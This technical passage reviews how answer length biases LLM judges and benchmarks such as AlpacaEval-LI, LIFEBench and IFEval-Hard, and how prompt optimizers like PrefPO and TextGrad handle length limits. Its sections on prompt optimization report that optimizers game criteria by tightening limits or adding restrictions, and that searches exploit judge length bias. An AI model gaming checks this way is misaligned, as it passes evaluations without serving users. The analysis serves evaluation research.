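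Wide bands also let the search exploit the judge's length bias. A 199-word answer is compared with a reference of about 146 words, while a 201-word answer is compared with one of about 355. If the bias is half a point per hundred words, as in the earlier worked example, the 199-word answer gains 0.27 points and the 201-word answer loses 0.77. The search would tend to settle on answers just below the boundary. Moving the boundaries at random in each round would prevent this, as would requesting a reference of the candidate's exact length.

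A designer can also keep the best answer in each length band and let the user choose a length at the end. MAP-Elites, a search method described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), divides solutions into cells by chosen features, compares each solution only with others in its cell, and keeps the best one. In one version the cells start large and shrink as the search proceeds, which would suit length matching because close matches are hard to find early.

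*Diverse Prompts* (2025) applied MAP-Elites to prompts, with features such as the number of examples and the depth of reasoning. MAP-Elites found high-quality prompts for over 60% of possible feature combinations in 21 of 28 runs, while random search did so in 6. The study did not use answer length as a feature, but a program can measure length at least as easily as depth of reasoning.

### Whether the extra length was worth it

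The main objection to matching is that it does not test whether a longer answer's extra length is justified. Suppose a 500-word answer includes a warning that would not fit in a 300-word answer. Matching compares the longer answer with another 500-word answer that includes the same warning, so it gets no credit for the addition.

People value some of the added length. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time over ordinary references, but only 56.0% over references matched for length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that its judges chose the longer of two answers in 64.9% of comparisons and that people did so in 60.2%. Matching for length removes the judge's whole preference for longer answers, but a designer may want to remove only the part that people don't share.

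Reporting quality at several lengths answers part of this objection. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) measured a model's win rate at several requested lengths. Even with Dubois and colleagues' adjustment, the win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A single figure would not have shown that range or the length at which the model did best.

Win rates from separate bands can't be compared directly, because the opponent differs from band to band. A prompt that wins 60% of the time at both 200 and 600 words may be far more useful at one length than at the other. Someone still has to compare answers across lengths, and a judge that favours longer answers shouldn't do it. In the earlier worked example, the judge would pick 600 words over 100 or 300, but the reader would pick 300.

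The judge can make the many comparisons within each length, where its length bias largely cancels out, and people can make the few comparisons between lengths. With three lengths, a reader needs to make only two comparisons per question, short against middle and middle against long.

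## Length limits stated in the instruction

Someone who knows how long an answer should be can put the length in the prompt. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, so whether an answer is too long is a matter of taste. If the prompt adds "in 300 words or less", a program can check the limit by counting words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends stated limits because the right length depends on the setting, such as whether the answer will appear on a phone or a laptop.

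### AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added length limits to two existing benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, to create AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI ("LI" stands for "length-instructed"). Each question begins with an instruction to answer in at most a given number of words. The limit is the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original question. AlpacaEval-LI has 802 questions, because three of the original 805 already specified a length. MT-Bench-LI pairs the opening questions of 80 conversations with three sampled limits each, for 240 prompts.

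The shortest answer also serves as the opponent. A program checks the length of the tested answer, which automatically loses if it exceeds the limit by even one word. Otherwise, GPT-4 judges the two answers, seeing the original question but not the limit. An answer that passes the check can't be longer than its opponent, so a judge's preference for long text can't give it an advantage. That preference can still count against a much shorter answer, which gives an optimizer a reason to use all the words allowed.

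The table shows results on AlpacaEval-LI. The first column of figures gives the share of answers that exceeded the limit when the prompt didn't mention it. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Over the limit, limit not stated | Over the limit, limit stated | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
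| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3-70B | 84.2% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.6% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Stating the limit shortened every model's answers, but by very different amounts. Llama 3-70B had the highest win rate of the six because it usually stayed within the limit, although three other models had higher win rates when only answers within the limit were counted. That comparison is rough, since each model stayed within the limit on different questions. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exceeded limits above 200 words especially often. On MT-Bench-LI, it exceeded the limit in 44.2% of its answers, compared with about 20% for both Llama 3 models.

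These models are now more than two years old, and their violation rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Even in 2024, the failures were partly due to training. One Llama 2 model had a violation rate of 7.1% after fine-tuning on examples with stated limits, compared with 65.8% after similar training without such examples.

### LIFEBench

AlpacaEval-LI tests only upper limits, mostly of a few hundred words or less. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range. It has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of long documents. It sets ten lengths for each task, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese, and states each length as "equal to", "at most" and "at least", which makes 10,800 prompts.

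For each response, the program calculates the length deviation

LD = (response length − requested length) / requested length.

For an exact length, it converts the deviation into a score from 0 to 100:

LS = 100e^(5 × LD) if the response is too short,

LS = 100e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long or exactly right.

If the prompt asks for exactly 256 words, a response of 320 words has a deviation of 64/256, or 0.25, and scores 100e^(−0.5), or about 61. A response of 192 words is short by the same amount and scores 100e^(−1.25), or about 29. Zhang and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a user can cut an overlong text but would have to write more to fix a short one. The score has separate versions for "at most" and "at least" limits.

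Averaging the deviations themselves would be misleading. If one response is 50% too long and another is 50% too short, their average deviation is zero, but their average score is about 22.

The table shows average scores over all ten lengths for five of the 26 models.

| Model | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
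| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

GPT-4o scored 97.0 on LIFEBench's "at most" limits but had a 39% violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI, probably mainly because LIFEBench's limits are looser. Half of them are 512 words or more, which many ordinary answers would never reach. On AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-4o's usual answer exceeded the limit for more than three-quarters of the questions. An adherence figure for an upper limit therefore means little without the rate at which the same model would exceed that limit if the prompt didn't state it.

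With exact lengths, scores depended heavily on how much text the prompt requested.

| Requested length | Scores for exact lengths |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, while 8 of the 26 models scored below 60 |
| 256 to 2,048 | o3-mini stayed above 70, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37 |
| 4,096 and 8,192 | No model consistently scored above 40 |

When asked for 8,192 words, some models stopped early or refused, and such responses made up more than 10% of the total on average. Summaries scored lowest for 19 of the 26 models, possibly because their source documents are so long. In a separate test with source texts cut to different lengths, 21 models followed the requested length less closely as the texts got longer.

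Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to report the word count of their own responses. The models tended to underestimate when they exceeded a short limit and overestimate when they fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B reported counts that matched the instruction even when its responses didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better at short lengths when it could reason first, because it wrote a draft, counted the words and revised, but this failed at longer lengths.

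Later papers have changed the test, so LIFEBench scores aren't always comparable. *Length Value Model* (2026) counts tokens instead of words, using each model's own tokenizer. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, leaves out targets of 4,000 words or more, where the original scores were lowest. It also describes the length score as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation, rather than the exponential curve above.

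### Exact lengths on 2026 models

The models LIFEBench tested are also out of date. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 100 short questions with exact targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered each question three times. A program counted every visible word in the response, including headings, whereas Han and Kim's 20-word limit covered only one field.

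Eleven models answered in exactly that many words 49.5% of the time on average when told to do so; technical problems affected the other two models. The average error was 0.71 words, so misses were typically by a word or two. When the prompt allowed anything from 8 to 12 words, success rose to 89.4%, averaged over six of the models.

The wording of the instruction mattered almost as much as the limit.

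| Wording of the exact limit | Success |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

Negative wording is only part of the explanation. In one test, nine models followed the plain instruction 54.9% of the time, but followed a positive sentence with the number near the end only 36.7% of the time. These differences gave people little trouble. For each wording, five annotators judged at least 90% of the instructions to require exactly N words.

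The wording also changed the rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 came first of eleven with the plain instruction and fifth with the last wording in the table, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. A prompt optimizer can therefore improve adherence by rewording a limit without changing the number. It can also reduce adherence by accident. CAPO's mutation step, for example, rephrases the whole instruction, and a rephrased limit may work less well even though it means the same thing.

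Models can meet length limits much better with feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models 480 writing tasks, each with an exact word count and some required words or phrases. After each draft, a program reported the current count, the number of words to add or remove, and any required words or phrases that were missing, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.6% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 96.2%. Other recent models did much worse, with GLM-5.2 at 68.5% and Qwen3.7 Plus at 43.0%.

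The weaker models often failed to act on correct feedback. Given the same 240 first drafts, Llama 3.1-8B eventually met the requirements in 76.2% of cases and GLM-4-9B in 12.9%. In another test, Qwen3-30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when told to do anything from cutting ten words to adding twenty. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation made some models more likely to try something new, but didn't reliably help them finish the task.

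Neither study measures how often current models exceed an ordinary "at most" limit, and there seems to be no published rate for 2026. An upper limit of 300 words is much easier to meet than an exact count, so a rate near GPT-4 Turbo's 49% would be surprising for the strongest models. A designer can measure the rate by running the starting prompt a few dozen times.

### Pass-or-fail checks and graded scores

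A pass-or-fail check has the same weakness as scoring every overlong response zero, because both count a near miss as a complete failure. LIFEBench's graded score gives 78 points to a nine-word response when the request was for exactly eight words. The table compares the two approaches for a length of 256 words.

| Words in the response | Graded score for "exactly 256" | Passes "exactly 256" | Passes "at most 256" |
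|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 16 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 192 | 29 | No | Yes |
| 256 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 320 | 61 | No | No |
| 512 | 14 | No | No |

A revision that shortens responses from 512 words to 320 raises the graded score from 14 to 61, so the search is more likely to keep it. A pass-or-fail check is better when a response even one word over the limit is unusable, as with a form field that accepts at most 256 words. Such a response could still score 99 on a graded scale.

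LIFEBench's graded score would also push a search toward responses slightly over the target, because it penalizes overruns less than shortfalls. If response lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the target, the average score is highest when responses average about 5% over, or 269 words for a target of 256. That may be acceptable when the instruction gives a target length, but it is wrong when the instruction gives a maximum.

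The empty response in the first row passes an upper limit, and it would also escape a graded penalty on overruns. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* includes a milder case, from a Llama 3-8B model that the researchers had trained to obey limits. When a user asked for help with handwriting, in 20 words or less, the model replied only that it would be happy to help. That reply passes because it is 12 words long by the researchers' count, which splits "I'd" in two. With a limit of 40 words, the same model used 31 and recommended regular practice, a good grip and guidelines on the page. Some of that advice would have fitted into 20 words.

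A search that maximized only the pass rate could select a prompt that asks for one-word answers. AlpacaEval-LI guards against this by sending every passing answer to the judge, where real advice should beat an empty promise of help. A minimum length would be a weaker safeguard, because the model could meet it with filler.

### How PrefPO searches

PrefPO, a prompt optimizer by Singhal and colleagues, provides direct evidence of how a search affects stated length limits. The user supplies a starting prompt and a list of criteria in plain language, such as "Response must have less than 300 words". If there is only one starting prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a variant. In each round, the program picks two prompts at random from its pool and runs both. GPT-5, the judge, reads the outputs and the criteria, picks the better output and explains what the other one lacks. GPT-5 then uses that explanation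 to rewrite the losing prompt. The new prompt joins the pool and the old ones stay, so a bad rewrite doesn't replace a good prompt.

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on prompts from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that code can check. Its length checks cover words, sentences and paragraphs, and every check is pass-or-fail. They kept the 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 runs and called this harder set IFEval-Hard. They optimized each prompt separately for 15 rounds, with GPT-4o writing the responses. They compared PrefPO only with TextGrad, because GEPA and MIPROv2 optimize one instruction for many questions.

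A judge guided the search. At the end, the program ran each prompt 20 times and chose the first one that passed every time, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did. Good writing beyond the stated criteria earned no credit at either stage.

| Method | Passed all 20 runs | Average pass rate | Length relative to the original | Flagged for gaming the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 92.7% | 14.7 times | 86% |
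| PrefPO | 82.4% | 91.5% | 4.7 times | 37% |
| PrefPO with minimal changes | 75.7% | 88.7% | 2.2 times | 31% |

GPT-4o passed 39.9% of the time with the original prompts, so both optimizers helped a great deal. Their pass rates differ by much less than the margin of error, but one produced much longer prompts than the other. The lengths are averages over all the prompts each search produced.

In one task, the model has to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a set phrase. TextGrad's prompt for this task has 4,002 characters, and PrefPO's has 350. TextGrad's prompt bans tabs, curly quotation marks and accented letters, and lists checks for the model to run before submitting. Both prompts passed every time, so most of TextGrad's additions were probably unnecessary.

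Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's prompts grow less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes build up more slowly than when an optimizer keeps revising a single prompt. A PrefPO variant partly supports this. It always compared the two highest-rated prompts instead of choosing at random, which concentrates the revisions on fewer prompts, and its prompts grew to 6.4 times their original length. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that pairwise comparison leads to more cautious edits than scoring prompts one at a time, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

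The version of PrefPO with minimal changes differs from ordinary PrefPO by a single request in the optimizer's instructions. That request cut prompt length by more than half, but the share of prompts that passed all 20 runs fell by almost 7 percentage points, so some of the extra text was evidently useful.

Singhal and colleagues also tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks with known answers, where its average accuracy was 87.5%, close to MIPROv2's 87.3% and GEPA's 87.0%. The judge was given the correct answers in those runs, and without them PrefPO's accuracy was 83.9%. The judging prompt for these tasks included a warning not to "index on length of reasoning too much", but the one for IFEval-Hard did not.

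### How optimizers changed the limits

Singhal and colleagues define prompt hacking as adding restrictions that the criteria don't call for, to make a pass more likely. GPT-4.1 checked each prompt against its criteria three times, and the majority verdict decided whether to flag it. Several of the published examples involve length. The first two rows come from the main results, and the rest come from sample prompts in the instructions to the grading models.

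| Requirement | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Limit of 300 words | A limit of 200 words |
| At least 50 sentences | Exactly 65 sentences |
| Fewer than 200 words | At most 150 words |
| Fewer than 300 words, blog post | At most 280 words, preferably 240 to 270 |
| Fewer than 300 words, essay | At most 280 words, preferably 180 to 220 |
| At least 900 words | 950 to 1,100 words or more, as a target |

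The prompts set length targets below the user's maximums and above the user's minimums to leave a safety margin. The prompt for 65 sentences requires 30% more text than the user's minimum, although no judge in this test had a reason to reward length. An optimizer can therefore lengthen responses just to pass a length check.

Some margin is sensible because response lengths vary, and the way Singhal and colleagues chose the final prompt increased the incentive for a wide margin. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words and the maximum is 300. Responses that average 274 words pass a single run about 90% of the time. To have the same chance of passing 20 runs in a row, they must average about 249 words. GPT-4o's lengths probably varied less than this, because Singhal and colleagues used a setting that reduces randomness. A 200-word limit leaves a much wider margin than either calculation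 supports.

In the earlier worked example, cutting an answer from 300 words to 200 lowers its value to the reader by about 0.4 points on the first task and about 1 point on the task that needs more explanation. Singhal and colleagues say that prompt hacking makes responses worse, but they didn't measure response quality, so the actual loss is unknown.

The exact flag rates need similar caution. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that asked for a response in English when the criteria didn't mention language. The rates cover every kind of added restriction, such as banned words, and Singhal and colleagues don't report how many involved length. They also didn't check GPT-4.1's flags against human judgments. Still, the gap between 86% and 37% is large enough that TextGrad probably did add more restrictions.

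GPT-4.1's instructions also make a doubtful distinction between limits and suggestions. Under them, a maximum of 150 words counts as hacking when the criteria allow up to 199, but the target of 950 to 1,100 words is acceptable because the prompt still states the true minimum of 900. A model may well write about 1,000 words whether the range is required or suggested. Comparing the responses themselves would be more informative. If responses to the optimized prompt average 190 words, and those that pass under the original prompt average 270, the search has in effect lowered the limit, however the prompt is worded.

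### Keeping the limit in place during a search

The simplest protection is to keep the limit out of the text that the optimizer can edit and have the program add the same sentence to every candidate prompt. The optimizer then can't delete or rephrase the limit, but it can still add a line elsewhere that asks for a different length, such as 180 words. Because Zhan and colleagues found large differences between wordings, the designer can test several beforehand and keep the one that works best.

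The score has to include quality to remove the incentive for that line. In an invented example, prompt A produces answers of about 190 words, which always pass and win 40% of their comparisons. Prompt B produces answers of about 270 words, of which 94% pass, and those that pass win 55% of the time.

| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 100% | 94% |
| Chance of passing 20 runs in a row | 100% | 29% |
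| Win rate, with overlong answers counted as losses | 40% | 52% |

A does better on both scores based only on passing, and far better on the one that requires 20 passes in a row. B does better on the win rate used in AlpacaEval-LI. If the judge prefers long text, that may explain part of B's advantage, but the length limit restricts how far the search can exploit this preference.

Code should count the words. PrefPO's judge, GPT-5, received the outputs and the criteria but no word counts, so it had to estimate whether each output met the limit. The optimized prompts have the same weakness when they instruct the model to count its words before answering. The models tested in LIFEBench were poor at counting their own words, and although newer models may be better, a program can count exactly with almost no computation. The program can also give the optimizer the average length, such as 340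 words, instead of only the feedback that responses are too long.

Even a good prompt will sometimes produce an answer over the limit. The program can then send the answer back with the exact number of words to cut, as Jiang and colleagues did. This may not work with a weak model. If a revised draft is identical to an earlier one, the program should request a fresh answer or switch to a stronger model.
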